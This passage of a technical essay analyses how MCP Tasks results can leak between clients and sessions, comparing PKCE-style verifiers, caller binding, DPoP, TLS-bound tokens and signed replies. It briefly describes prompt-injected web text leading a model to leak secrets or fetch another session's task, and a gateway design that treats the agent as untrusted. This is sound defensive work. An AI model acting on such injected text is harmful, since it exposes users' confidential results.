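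Checking every five seconds for a whole day would take a chain of 17,280 values, which an ordinary processor can produce in well under a second. However, the host has to choose the chain's length in advance, and the extension allows tasks with no time limit, so a long-running task would need a way to start a new chain before the old one ran out.

Lost messages cause more trouble. If the server accepts *x2* but its reply never arrives, the host cannot send *x2* again and must use *x1* instead. If the request itself was lost, the server is still waiting for *x2* when *x1* arrives, so it must be able to hash a value more than once before comparing. An attacker who copied *x2* from the lost request could also use it before the host's next message reached the server. The chain prevents reuse of values the server has already accepted, so it protects against someone who reads old logs but not against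 an intermediary that can hold messages back.

A hash chain also conflicts with a deliberate choice in the extension. Chang and McCaffrey kept `tasks/get` free of side effects so that any layer between host and server could safely repeat a request or store the reply, but with a hash chain, every check changes what the server will accept next. Even the plain verifier needs some care, because a cache that looked up replies by task ID alone would return the summary without checking the verifier.

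Another repair would have the client reveal the verifier only once, when the result is ready. The server would report a task's status to anyone with the ID but withhold the result until it received the verifier. Bansal and Chang's original design was better suited to this because it had separate methods for checking the status and collecting the result (`tasks/result`). Chang and McCaffrey merged the two, so a server must now return the result with the status as soon as the task is complete. The repair would restore the separate step, but it would leave the status messages and the server's questions open to anyone with the ID.

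Deleting the result after the first successful retrieval, to match OAuth's single-use codes, would be risky. If the connection dropped after the server deleted the result but before it arrived, the employee would lose twenty minutes of work.

A digital signature on each request would prove possession of a key without revealing it, so there would be no need for a chain or a separate collection step. This requires a key pair instead of a simple random secret.

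### Every call and every task message

In OAuth, the client prepares a verifier when it is about to ask for a code. In the Tasks extension, the host can't predict which calls will become tasks, because the server alone decides and the host has no way to state a preference. A host that declares support for tasks must therefore attach a challenge to every call, including the request for New York's weather. If the weather server answers directly, the host discards the verifier and the challenge has no effect.

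This adds one random draw, one hash and roughly a hundred bytes to each call. More seriously, the server also determines which results are protected. The same tool might answer directly for a short contract and create a task for a long one, and only the long contract's result would require a verifier.

The server needs to check the verifier on `tasks/update` and `tasks/cancel` as well as `tasks/get`. Otherwise, someone with the task ID could approve a step that the employee would have refused, or stop the work. With a hash chain, all three messages would use up values from the same sequence, so a `tasks/cancel` that arrived before a `tasks/get` sent earlier could cause the server to reject the `tasks/get`.

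A subscription needs a verifier for each task on its list. The extension lists only task IDs, so the host would have to put the matching verifiers in `_meta`. The server already replies with the IDs it has agreed to watch, so it could leave out any that failed the check. `subscriptions/listen` is part of the core Model Context Protocol, not the Tasks extension, so developers would have to add the check where the two meet.

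Subscriptions otherwise suit the PKCE pattern better than repeated checks do. The host reveals the verifier once, and the result arrives on the same connection. If the connection drops, the host must send the verifier again. But once the server accepts a subscription, it cannot ask for proof again before it pushes a result. Model Context Protocol labels each pushed message with the JSON-RPC ID of the request that opened the stream, and those IDs repeat between clients. A server that confused two streams could still send the summary to the wrong one.

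### Who holds the verifier

The host program has to create the verifier and keep it out of the model's context. Sakimura and colleagues require a cryptographically random value, and a language model does not provide one by writing random-looking characters. The model may also leak text from its context by repeating it in an answer, including it in the arguments of another tool call, or following a web page's instruction to reveal it. If the context held both the task ID and the verifier, a single leak would expose both.

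The model does not need the verifier. With Tasks, the host program does the checking, and Chang and McCaffrey note that existing client software can do all of it internally and pass on only the finished result. Bansal and Chang report that one Amazon team had to fix a tool because the model invented job names when it had not listed the real ones first. A model might also miscopy a 43-character verifier.

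The research prototype in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) shows how a host can keep such values from the model. It addresses a different danger, that a tool's definition might change after the model reads it but before the call runs. A gateway in front of the tools issues a signed credential for each tool. The host removes and saves the credentials in the tool descriptions before the model sees the descriptions, and adds the right credential to `_meta` when it sends a call. Both host and gateway reject any entry the model supplies in that part of `_meta`. A host could handle verifiers in the same way.

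The host must also store each verifier under the session that made the call. Suppose the host lets its models query a task by ID, and text on a web page prompts the model in the trip-planning session to query the contract task. If the host looked up verifiers by task ID alone, it would find the correct one and send it, and the server would release the summary to the wrong session. If it searched only the trip-planning session's records, it would find no verifier and could refuse the request without contacting the server. Careful records therefore already prevent this leak within a single host program.

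The server's check matters more when the two sessions run under the same account in separate copies of the host program, perhaps on different machines. Both copies present valid access tokens for that account, but only one has the verifier, so the server can distinguish them, much as PKCE distinguishes two logins started by the same website.

Separate copies also make it harder to share work. An agent may pass part of its job to a second agent under its direction, called a subagent. If both run in the same host program, the host can check on the task for the subagent without sharing the verifier. If the subagent runs elsewhere, the host must collect the result and forward it, or send the subagent the verifier. A subagent with the verifier can read the result, respond to the server's requests for input and cancel the task, and the server cannot distinguish it from the original host.

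A hash chain lets a host limit how many messages a subagent can send, but not what kind. In the three-step example, the host can give the subagent *x1* and keep *x0* for the third check. The subagent can compute *x2* from *x1*, so it can make the first two checks, and either of them might return the result.

Chang and McCaffrey recommend that clients save task IDs in durable storage so that they can resume after a restart. To recover its tasks after a crash, the host would have to save the verifiers as well. If it saved each one unencrypted beside its task ID, anyone who stole a copy of that storage could retrieve every result still on the server.

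### Servers that do not identify their callers

The verifier is most useful on a server that has no other way to recognise a task's owner. Chang and McCaffrey expect servers to tie each task to an authenticated caller where they can, but concede that many cannot. In those cases, they write, "the task ID becomes the only line of defense against contamination".

Such servers are common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that 3,233, or 40.55%, offered their tools without any authentication. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key or password, so the lower figure is the better estimate of how many servers cannot tell their callers apart. Neither figure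 is a count of servers that support tasks.

FastMCP is a Python framework for building MCP servers. According to its *keys*, it stores an authenticated caller's task under a key that includes the caller's identity. It stores all other tasks in a shared area under keys such as `anon:task456:tool:my_tool`, which don't identify the caller. If two unauthenticated callers use the same server, only their task IDs separate their results.

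A stored challenge would give each of those tasks an owner without requiring anyone to create an account. The server would not know who the caller was, but it could verify that the program collecting the result had either requested it or received the secret from the program that did.

The benefit depends on what the tool returns. Anyone can call the tools on an open server, so a stranger who wants a weather report can request one and has no reason to steal a task ID. But a stranger could not get the contract summary by calling the same tool, because the summary derives from a document that the employee supplied. If the task ID leaked on an open server, the verifier might be the only thing protecting the summary.

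SDK developers could build the check into their libraries because it needs no user accounts or server-specific settings. The host's library would create and send the challenge, and the server's library would refuse any task request without the matching verifier. Someone who had never set up authentication could then get the protection by updating the library. An outside tester could check that it worked by creating a task and trying to collect the result with the wrong verifier.

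## The case for checking the authenticated caller

If a tool server requires its callers to log in, it can protect a stored result by recording who asked for it and refusing everyone else. The host program has no extra secret to keep, and the protocol needs no new field. MCP's design documents take this approach to handles. The check distinguishes between users, but not between two sessions logged in as the same user.

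### A handle as a name

The fullest statement of the approach is in SEP-2567, the proposal that removed sessions from MCP. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, compares a handle with the ID of a Google document. That ID appears in the document's web address and in browser histories, but Google does not depend on keeping it secret because an access list determines who can open the document.

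By the same reasoning, the basket ID `bsk_a1b2c3` only names a basket. Alexander recommends that a server with authentication check the pair `(handle, auth_context)` on every call. The second item is what the server knows about the caller from the credentials on that request. For a shopping basket, the check could work like this:

1. The employee's host program calls `create_basket` with an access token. The server validates the token, reads the user's ID from it and stores that ID as the basket's owner.
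2. A later `add_item` call arrives with the basket ID and a token. The server validates this token too and reads the user ID.
3. The server looks up the basket and compares the two user IDs. It adds the item only if they match.

Alexander expects handles to leak into chat logs, copy-paste buffers and the prompts of subagents, which the old session IDs did not reach. With the check in place, someone who finds a handle still has to log in as its owner to use it.

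A server without authentication has no caller identity to compare, so the handle becomes a bearer credential. Alexander recommends that such a server generate handles with at least 128 bits from a secure random generator and limit their lifetime, as with a password-reset link. All of this is guidance, since MCP gives handles no special status.

### Why MCP gave up its sessions

If MCP had kept session IDs, a server could have compared them as well as users. Alexander's main objection to sessions is that nobody could tell what one represented. ChatGPT opened a new MCP session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, while web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost none resumed an old session after a restart. A developer who stored a shopping basket under the session ID might therefore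 lose it before the next call, or share it among all of a user's conversations.

Sessions also gave everything the same scope. In Alexander's example, several subagents research products for one order. They should share a basket, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with one another's browsing, and if each has its own session, they fill separate baskets. With handles, the lead agent creates one basket and gives its ID to all the subagents, and each subagent creates its own browser.

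The third problem was repeated work. A server could offer different tools in different sessions, so a host had to fetch the tool list again for each session. A host running twenty subagents against ten servers would make 200 requests, but would need only ten if the list did not depend on the session.

Few developers seem to have relied on sessions. Alexander reports an automated survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. The survey found no application-level use of the session ID in 90.0% of them. Another 2.5% stored application data under the session ID, and 0.5% tied authentication data to it, including PKCE verifiers from OAuth logins. The survey counted code repositories, so it doesn't show how many people used those servers.

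### The missing requirement for tasks

Checking the authenticated caller matters more for tasks than for baskets, because a task ID can be used to retrieve a finished result. Successive MCP documents strengthened the requirement for this check, but the extension text then omitted it.

SEP-1686, the October 2025 proposal by Bansal and Chang that added tasks to Model Context Protocol, recommended that servers tie each task to the MCP session that created it and to the caller's authentication, and reject requests from a different session or caller. It also recommended that servers unable to make either binding say so in their documentation.

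The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification dropped the session and made binding to the "authorization context" compulsory. If a request came with such a context, the server had to bind the task to it and reject attempts from any other context to read or cancel the task. Ten days later, in *Questions about MCP Tasks*, the developer kevinswiber (2025) asked whether this idea was deliberately limited to tasks, since other parts of the protocol also needed it on servers with many customers.

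SEP-2663, in which Chang and McCaffrey redesigned tasks as an extension, kept the obligation. Its "Auth binding" paragraph requires servers to check, on every task-related request, that the client has permission to access the task. The text of the Model Context Protocol extension contains the proposal's other three security paragraphs word for word but omits this one.

Mindgard discovered the omission and traced it through the project's version history. The commit that added the requirement to the proposal also created the extension text without it, so nobody deleted it later. The project's conformance suite, which tests whether software follows the specification, lists the requirement but excludes it because a tester cannot observe a server's internal permission checks. This exclusion does not explain the omission, because the suite excludes the rule about unguessable task IDs on similar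 grounds and that rule is still in the extension. Mindgard concludes that someone made a mistake while consolidating the documents, which seems the most likely explanation.

Mindgard describes the lost sentence as a stronger version of the recommendation in SEP-1686, but the November 2025 specification had already made the check compulsory. The project therefore lost a rule that was in force, not just a proposed one. SEP-2663 does not fill the gap, because a notice now marks it as a historical record and the current specification as authoritative.

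Developers can still add the check to their servers, and some frameworks, such as FastMCP, already separate tasks by authenticated caller. But the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Python SDK warns that, with the older experimental tasks, a server in stateless mode gives a task to anyone who presents its exact ID. Developers who want to restrict those tasks by user have to write their own handlers.

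Developers who follow the official guidance can easily repeat the omission. Model Context Protocol's guide for server developers has six steps, from advertising support to handling cancellation, and none involves comparing the caller with the task's owner. Vaswani's walkthrough of the extension, published eight days after Mindgard's findings, does not mention the comparison either. Tasks clearly illustrate Kale's (2026) argument, in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, that the July 2026 version as a whole moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers.

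The MCP project does not appear to have announced a correction by early December 2026. The timeline in Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026) shows that the company reported the problem on 30 July and published it on 20 August, but records no fix. Meanwhile, Anthropic announced on 24 November, in *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), that Tasks were generally available in Claude.

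A correction would need one paragraph, and the extension can be updated without waiting for a core specification release. The project has shown some interest in the subject. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and enterprise-ready security among its priorities. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) named Luca Chang, who co-wrote both tasks proposals, as a release manager for the next version.

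### Why a valid token does not establish ownership

MCP's core authorization rules require a server to confirm that each access token was issued for that server and to make sure that no data goes to unauthorized parties. Mindgard argues that these rules don't fully cover tasks, because they require a check of the token's audience, the service for which it is valid, but don't specify which stored objects the caller may see.

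Suppose the employee and a colleague both use a summarising service. Their tokens might contain these fields:

```
             issuer (iss)     audience (aud)       user (sub)
employee     login.example    summaries.example    u-417
colleague    login.example    summaries.example    u-902
```

The colleague finds the ID of the employee's contract task in a shared transcript and sends `tasks/get`. The server checks whether the colleague's token is genuine, current and meant for `summaries.example`. It is, so the audience check passes. To protect the summary, the server also has to look up the task's owner, `u-417`, and compare it with the caller's ID, `u-902`.

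The phrase about unauthorized parties does not define who is authorized to see a particular task. A careful developer might take it to require an ownership check, but a developer who reads it as a rule about tokens will reasonably think that validating the token is enough.

The server should also store the issuer and user fields, which together identify the person and stay the same when the token changes. If it stored the token instead, it would refuse the rightful owner when the host replaced an expiring token during a long task. The client ID identifies only the host software, which thousands of people may use. Mindgard adds that the server should determine the user's identity itself and never accept an identifier that the caller supplies.

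Even when the server records the right owner, the extension does not tie a task's lifetime to the owner's access. A task with no time limit can keep running after an administrator revokes the owner's account. Mindgard advises servers to refuse unlimited lifetimes and to decide in advance what happens to running tasks when the owner loses access.

### A binding that the server makes for itself

The same July 2026 release contains a much more careful binding for a different purpose. When a server needs an answer from the user before it can finish a call, it now ends the request early and returns its question, and the host program repeats the call with the answer. Servers used to send the question while the original request stayed open. Because the repeated call may reach a different copy of the server, the first copy can include a string called `requestState`, which the host must send back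 unchanged.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the returned string as if an attacker had written it. If the string affects permissions, access to data or the application's decisions, the server must protect it against alteration. One method is an HMAC, a short tag that the server computes from the string and a secret key. Anyone who changes the string without knowing the key cannot produce a matching tag. Another is AEAD, a form of encryption that also detects changes.

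*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that asks for confirmation before it deletes three files. Without protection, a malicious client could skip the confirmation by changing the stored step from 1 to 2, and could make the system's password file the target instead of the three files. The server would then continue as though the user had agreed.

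To prevent reuse elsewhere, the specification recommends putting three further items inside the protected string: the authenticated principal, a short expiry time, and an identifier for the original request, such as its method and a digest (a hash) of its important parameters. If the employee asks at 10:00 to delete files `a`, `b` and `c`, the server might build this:

```
payload = {
  principal: "u-417",
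  expires:   "10:05",
  method:    "tools/call",
  digest:    SHA-256("delete_files", ["a", "b", "c"]),
  step:      "awaiting confirmation"
}
tag          = HMAC-SHA256(server_key, payload)
requestState = payload and tag, encoded as one string
```

When a retry arrives, the server recomputes the tag before it uses anything in the payload. It then compares the principal with the caller's token, the expiry with the clock, and the digest with a new hash of the retry's parameters.

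| Retry with this `requestState` | Deciding check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The employee confirms deletion of `a`, `b` and `c` at 10:02 | All checks pass | The server deletes the files |
| The colleague, `u-902`, copies the string and sends the same request | Principal | The server refuses |
| The employee's host asks to delete `payroll` instead | Digest | The server refuses |
| A client edits the payload | HMAC tag | The server refuses |
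| The employee confirms at 10:07 | Expiry | The server refuses |
| The employee's host sends the 10:02 retry again at 10:03 | All checks pass | **The server runs the deletion again** |

The last row illustrates a warning in the specification. The recommended fields limit the time available for replay and prevent reuse by another user or for another request, but they do not guarantee single use. Deleting the same files twice may be harmless, but when repeating an action would do harm, as with paying an invoice, the server itself must prevent the repeat. Körbächer suggests including a unique number in the string and recording it when the server acts. All copies of the server must share that record, since two retries could reach different copies at the same moment. For such operations, the server still has to keep some of the stored state that `requestState` was meant to avoid.

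The tag also doesn't cover the user's answer, which the host program supplies separately, so a malicious host could report a confirmation that nobody gave.

This is almost the reverse of PKCE, because the server holds the only secret and the client carries a value it cannot alter. Anyone who copies that value and can also log in as the employee can use it.

MCP does not use `requestState` to collect task results, but a server could apply the same method to task IDs by putting the owner's identity and a tag in each one. Any copy of the server could then reject the wrong user before looking up the task. Oddly, the same release recommends a principal check for a question that may stay open for five minutes but not for a result that a server may store indefinitely.

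### One user with two sessions

Suppose the employee runs the contracts session on an office computer and the trip-planning session on a laptop, and pastes part of the contracts transcript, including the contract task's ID, into the trip-planning session. The model on the laptop then requests that task. The laptop's token identifies the employee, who owns the task, so the server returns the contract summary to the trip-planning session.

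The server has applied its access rule correctly, because the employee is entitled to read the summary. Alexander regards such sharing as an advantage of handles, since a user can continue work in a new conversation or pass it to another agent. But the employee did not ask the trip-planning agent for the summary, and that agent may be reading untrusted web pages and sending messages to travel companies. `requestState` has the same limit, because the laptop session can repeat the deletion request with the copied string before 10:05 and pass every check.

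Restoring the session check from SEP-1686 would not have solved this because of how clients used MCP sessions. If a client opened a new session for every call, it would have created the task in one session and requested the result in another, so the server would have refused the client that created the task. A desktop program that kept one session from launch would have used the same session ID for all its windows, so the server could not have distinguished between them. The useful boundary is a single agent run, and only the host program can identify when a run begins and ends.

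### One service account for many users

The caller check fails more seriously when a platform runs agents for many people but logs in to the tool server as itself. OAuth lets a program get a token using its own credentials, with no user present. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes an MCP extension that standardises this for scheduled jobs and background agents. The token identifies the right principal if a nightly job acts only on behalf of the service that runs it.

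If the platform uses that token for all its customers, the token identifies the platform, and the server records the platform as the owner of every task. An agent working for one company can then present a task ID that belongs to another company, and the ownership check will pass, so the result goes to someone who has no right to see it. Only the platform's own records separate one customer's tasks from another's, and the misrouted replies in the TypeScript SDK show that an ordinary programming error can make such records fail.

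The best fix is for the platform to get a separate token for each user, so that the user field again identifies the person. That may be impossible if the users have no accounts with the tool server. The platform could instead add a user label to each call, and the server could store the platform's identity and the label together as the owner.

This seems to break Mindgard's rule against caller-supplied identifiers, but the risk is smaller than usual because the server still takes the platform's identity from the token. A false label could expose a user's results only to other users of the same platform. The server has to trust the platform to apply the labels correctly, but it already trusts the platform with all of those users' results.

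### What finer separation would add

A host program could choose a session label for each agent run and send it in the same way with every call. The server would store the label with the task and refuse requests that carried a different one. If the label is not secret, it prevents mistakes but not theft, because an attacker who has the user's token can copy it. A random label that the host keeps out of the model's context gives more protection, but the host sends it with every call, so one logged request would reveal it. A per-call secret, such as the PKCE-style verifier, limits that exposure to a single task.

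| Who presents the task ID | Check of user only | User and session label | User and per-call secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another user with their own token | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same user's other session, by mistake | **Accepts** | Refuses | Refuses |
| Another customer on a shared service account | **Accepts** | Refuses | Refuses |
| An attacker with the user's token | **Accepts** | Refuses only if the attacker lacks the label | Refuses unless the attacker has the secret |
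| The same user, resuming work on another device | Accepts | **Refuses** unless the host transfers the label | **Refuses** unless the host transfers the secret |

The second and third rows assume that the host program files its labels and secrets by session, not by task ID alone.

The last row describes the main drawback. Handles appear in tool results, so they are saved with the conversation, and Alexander counts it as a benefit that a user can reopen a chat on another device and continue. A secret that the host keeps out of the conversation is not saved with it. Unless the host's developers synchronised secrets between devices, the employee could start a task in the office and be unable to collect the result at home.

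A session label would also bring back the problem of subagents that share a basket but need separate browsers, because it gives everything in a session the same scope. A secret for each handle avoids this, because the lead agent could give subagents the basket's secret while each subagent kept the secret for its own browser. If a server needs to separate access more finely than by user, a secret for each handle therefore fits MCP's current design better than a new kind of session ID.

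Whether one user's sessions need that separation depends on how often handles end up in the wrong session, and nobody seems to have published a count. The failures in MCP software described earlier mostly concern separate clients or users, and Alexander's survey measured what developers had built rather than what went wrong. The company behind a widely used host program could collect this evidence by attaching a random label to each agent session for a month, having a cooperating server record mismatches without refusing the requests, and then asking a sample of users whether they had meant to move the task.

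If nearly all the mismatches came from people resuming work or handing it over, refusing them would cause more trouble than it prevented. If a noticeable share were accidents involving confidential results, servers could require the secret only for tools that return such results, and not for tools such as weather reports. Servers that accept shared service accounts should require a separate identity or label for each user from the start, without waiting for this test, because a single stray task ID can disclose one customer's documents to another.

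## The case for binding to a key or a connection

Anyone who records the host program's messages can copy an access token, a session label or a PKCE-style verifier, because the program has to send them. A key pair avoids this through a method called proof of possession. The host program signs each request with a private key that it never sends, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who records the request gets one signature but cannot produce another.

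OAuth has two standards for binding to a key or a connection, and recent drafts propose more for agents. All of them protect the request for a result. They don't ensure that the reply answers the right request or that only the requester can read it, which takes separate measures.

### DPoP: a signature on every request

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes an internet standard, RFC 9449, that ties an access token to a key pair the client chooses. When the client requests the token, it attaches a proof, a short signed message containing its public key. The authorization server links the token to that key. Every later request must include the token and a new proof signed with the matching private key.

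Suppose the host program running the contracts session sends `tasks/get` to the summarising service. Decoded, its proof might look like this:

```
typ:    dpop+jwt
alg:    ES256
jwk:    (the host's public key)

jti:    -BwC3ESc6acc2lTc
htm:    POST
htu:    https://summaries.example/mcp
iat:    1796464800
ath:    (SHA-256 hash of the access token)
nonce:  (a value the server sent recently)
```

| Field | Content | Purpose |
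|---|---|---|
| `typ` | The kind of message | Stops an attacker from passing off some other signed message as a proof |
| `alg` | The signature algorithm | Must use a public and a private key, so the server never needs the client's secret |
| `jwk` | The client's public key | Lets the server check the signature and compare the key with the token's |
| `jti` | A unique identifier, such as 96 random bits | Lets the server recognise a repeated proof |
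| `htm`, `htu` | The HTTP method, and the address without its query string | Stop an attacker from using the proof at another address |
| `iat` | The time of creation, here 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 | Lets the server reject old proofs |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Stops an attacker from pairing the proof with another token |
| `nonce` | An unpredictable value from the server, if it uses them | Stops anyone from preparing proofs far in advance |

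Fett and colleagues illustrate the need for the nonce with a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on an office computer, then uses them on a machine that does not hold the key.

DPoP fits MCP less well than it fits most web services. The signature covers the method and address of a request but not the body, because the exact form of an HTTP message can easily differ between two programs. Covering the method and address is often enough when every document has its own address. But MCP clients send all their messages by `POST` to one address per server, so a proof for listing the available tools would also work for collecting the contract summary. TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, protects the body in transit, but a program at the point where TLS ends could still change the task ID without invalidating the proof. The standard allows extra fields, so MCP's developers could prevent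 this by adding a hash of the body to the proof.

Refusing repeated proofs is also awkward because the server has to remember each `jti` until the proof expires. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible when several servers share an address but no stored state, an arrangement the July 2026 version of MCP encourages.

DPoP does not determine who owns a task, either. Even if the employee's office computer and laptop hold separate keys and tokens, the server will give the contract summary to either device unless it has stored the office computer's key with the task. The key can distinguish agent sessions only if the host program uses a separate one for each session, because a single key for the whole program covers every window.

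The standard includes a mechanism much like PKCE. The client can send a hash of its public key with the authorization request, in a field called `dpop_jkt`, and the server then accepts the code only with a proof signed with the matching private key. Fett and colleagues note that the client must use a new key for each authorization request to get the same protection against code injection that PKCE provides.

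A host could protect tasks the same way. It would send the hash of a public key with `tools/call`, instead of the hash of a random secret, and sign each `tasks/get`. Repeated checks would then need no hash chain. Like the verifier, this does not stop an attacker who starts the call with their own key.

### Certificates and single connections

In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves during the opening handshake that it holds the certificate's private key. RFC 8705, an OAuth standard from 2020, uses that proof to bind an access token to the certificate. According to *TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), an RFC 8705 token contains a hash of the client's certificate in a field named `x5t#S256`, and the tool server compares that hash with the certificate on the connection.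 The client signs once per handshake instead of once per request, but the token works on any connection that uses the same certificate.

Krishnan and colleagues propose narrowing this to a single connection. Both ends of a TLS connection can derive the same 32 bytes from the secrets of their handshake, using a function called the TLS exporter. The client puts these bytes, a hash of the token and the time into a proof, and signs it with the certificate's private key. The server derives the bytes itself and checks that they match those in the proof. An attacker who copies the token and the proof cannot use them on another connection, because every connection gives different bytes, even between the same two machines.

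The client can reuse this proof for every request with that token on that connection. Krishnan and colleagues consider this important for agents, which may make hundreds of calls without a person watching, pass work through several services, and run for days. If a job crosses *N* services with *M* requests to each, DPoP needs *N* × *M* signatures and their scheme needs *N*. For the twenty-minute contract summary, with a check every five seconds, DPoP would need 241 signatures and the connection proof would need one. One is enough only if the connection stays open and the server keeps a record that it verified the proof. Otherwise the proof goes stale, within five minutes if the server follows the draft's recommended limit.

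The saving in computation is small for most host programs, since an ordinary processor can make thousands of such signatures a second. It would matter more for a gateway handling traffic for thousands of agents.

The draft's security comparison is uneven. Krishnan and colleagues compare an attacker who has stolen a DPoP token and its key, and can use them anywhere, with one who has stolen a connection-bound token but not its key. As they acknowledge later in the draft, an attacker who has both the connection-bound token and the certificate's key can open a new connection and sign a valid proof for it. Their argument about where the keys are usually kept is stronger. A DPoP key tends to be in the same process as the token, whereas a separate program beside the agent, called a sidecar, can hold the TLS key. But a host's developers could also put a DPoP key in a separate process or in hardware.

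The "session" in the draft's title is a TLS connection, not an agent run. Krishnan and colleagues describe one connection carrying requests for 100 users, each with their own token and proof. If the employee's two windows share a connection and a token, they also share the proof, so the server cannot tell the windows apart.

The proposal has no official standing yet. Revision 07, dated 20 June 2026, is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and it expires on 22 December 2026 unless a new revision replaces it. The draft reports one implementation, whose source code is not public. In tests, the implementation rejected proofs copied to another connection or machine.

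### When every credential is valid

A server can verify the token, the key and the connection and still serve the wrong request. For example, when companies share a platform's service account, one company's agent can send another company's task ID. Nobody intended that agent to access the task, but the request passes because the platform's certificate is genuine, its token is current, the proof matches the connection and the task exists.

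Okutomi (2026), in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, calls this failure "context diversion". To prevent it, a server must determine from its own records and trusted policy which service, customer, agent, task and target it expects, and accept the request only if all the verified material matches. The server must check any customer name or task description supplied by the caller against these expected values, and never use it to set them.

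Okutomi accepts that a proof like that of Krishnan and colleagues can establish the connection, but points out that it doesn't establish the task or the target. His draft therefore fills the TLS exporter's optional context, which Krishnan and colleagues leave empty, with the task, the target, a hash of the signed grant of authority and a single-use number from the server. The exporter then produces different bytes for two tasks on the same connection, so a proof for one fails for the other. However, each interaction needs a new proof, which gives up much of the saving.

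This draft is also an individual submission. Revision 06, from July 2026, expires on 31 January 2027. Its intended status is Informational, so publication would not make it a standard. It leaves message formats to later documents, so two programs that follow it could still be incompatible.

### The request, the reply and the reader

None of these schemes would have stopped the TypeScript SDK from sending one client's contract summary to another. Both clients made legitimate requests, and the error came afterwards. Three protections are easy to confuse here:

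- **Binding the request** shows the server that a particular key holder made this exact request.
- **Binding the reply to its request** shows the host program which request a result answers.
- **Restricting the reader** makes the result unreadable to anyone but the requester.

For binding a reply to its request, the IETF has a standard called HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421). A server can sign chosen parts of its reply and, with a flag named `req`, parts of the request that triggered it. For a short contract that the summarising tool handles at once, the server might sign these lines:

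```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": (hash of the reply's body)
"@method";req: POST
"@path";req: /mcp
"content-digest";req: (hash of the request's body)
```

The host program must keep its copy of the request until the reply arrives, because the reply does not repeat the request's values and the program has to fill them in from that copy. The signature can cover the request's body only if the client sent a hash of it, normally in the `Content-Digest` header.

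If the employee and a colleague both call `list_meetings` without arguments, and both client libraries number the call 2, the two request bodies can be identical. A signed reply to one would then pass as a reply to the other, even though the two people have different calendars. Adding a random value to each request prevents this. The value must be unique but, unlike a PKCE verifier, it doesn't need to be secret.

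The IETF recommends against signing the request's signature instead of its parts, because a signature over another signature does not reliably cover what the inner one covered. The developers of one specification that had required this practice temporarily removed their section on HTTP signatures, according to *Issue with http sig request/response binding*.

The code that computes a result also has to bind it to the request that started the computation. If the HTTP software on a server with the TypeScript SDK's fault had signed the reply after choosing the connection, it would have produced a valid signature over the contract summary and the other client's weather request.

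Signing a reply does not hide its contents, so the wrong recipient can still read it. To let only the host read the result, the host would send a public encryption key with its call. The server would encrypt the result with a random one-time key, then encrypt that key with the host's public key. MCP does not appear to define a way to do this. Here too the server must store the host's key with the original call, since a key it looks up when sending the reply could belong to the wrong client.

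### One call with all three protections

The contracts session sends a short agreement to the summarising tool. The host program has made a signing key and a separate encryption key for the session.

1. The host puts the agreement, a random value and its public encryption key into a `tools/call` message. It hashes the body and signs the hash with the method and address.
2. The server checks the signature, confirms that the signing key belongs to a permitted caller, and keeps the body's hash and the encryption key with the job.
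3. The tool writes the summary. The server encrypts it to the stored key.
4. The server signs the encrypted summary together with the hash of the original request.
5. The host checks that signature against its own copy of the request. If it matches, the host decrypts the summary and adds it to the contracts session's context.

| What goes wrong | Signed request | Signed reply | Encrypted result |
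|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy replaces the agreement on its way to the server | The server refuses | No help against this | No help against this |
| The server sends the summary to another client | No effect | The other host can detect the error, but **can read the summary** | The other host cannot read it |
| An attacker sends the host a false summary | No effect | The host refuses it | **The host may accept it**, since anyone can encrypt to a public key |
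| The host decrypts the summary and puts it in the trip-planning session | No effect | No effect | No effect |

If the server creates a task for a long contract, its final reply answers the last `tasks/get` request, so the `req` flag ties the summary to that request and not to the original `tools/call`. To tie the summary to the original call, the server would have to include the call's hash in the body it signs.

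### What recent papers prove

Formal work on agents has concentrated on binding requests. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, treat the language model and the software that runs it as untrusted. When the agent proposes an action, such as emailing an invoice, a trusted gateway adds the authenticated caller and session. It writes the whole request in a fixed form and computes a keyed hash:

```
h = HMAC-SHA256(key, fixed form of (action, caller, session, inputs, context))
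```

A policy engine approves or refuses that hash, much as MCP's `requestState` can tie a confirmation to a digest of the request. Only a separate executor can reach the email service. Before it acts, it recomputes the hash from the request it received and checks that the approval is recent and unused.

Ma and Schmid prove a limit on an attacker who controls the agent completely and tries to get an unapproved, altered or repeated request past the executor:

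```
P(attack succeeds) ≤ P(forged approval) + P(two different requests share a hash)
```

The proof rules out each possible attack in turn. Unless the attacker has forged an approval or found two requests with the same hash, the executor must have the request that the policy engine approved. With a 256-bit hash and a billion requests, the chance that any two share a hash is about 2^-197.

The argument depends heavily on its premises. The fixed form must include everything that affects the outcome. If it omitted an email's blind-copy list, an attacker could add a recipient without changing the hash. Every external action must also pass through the executor, and the executor's record of used approvals must survive a crash. In the paper's own tests, the executor refused all 25 attacks, including requests with another caller's or session's ID, and accepted all four legitimate requests.

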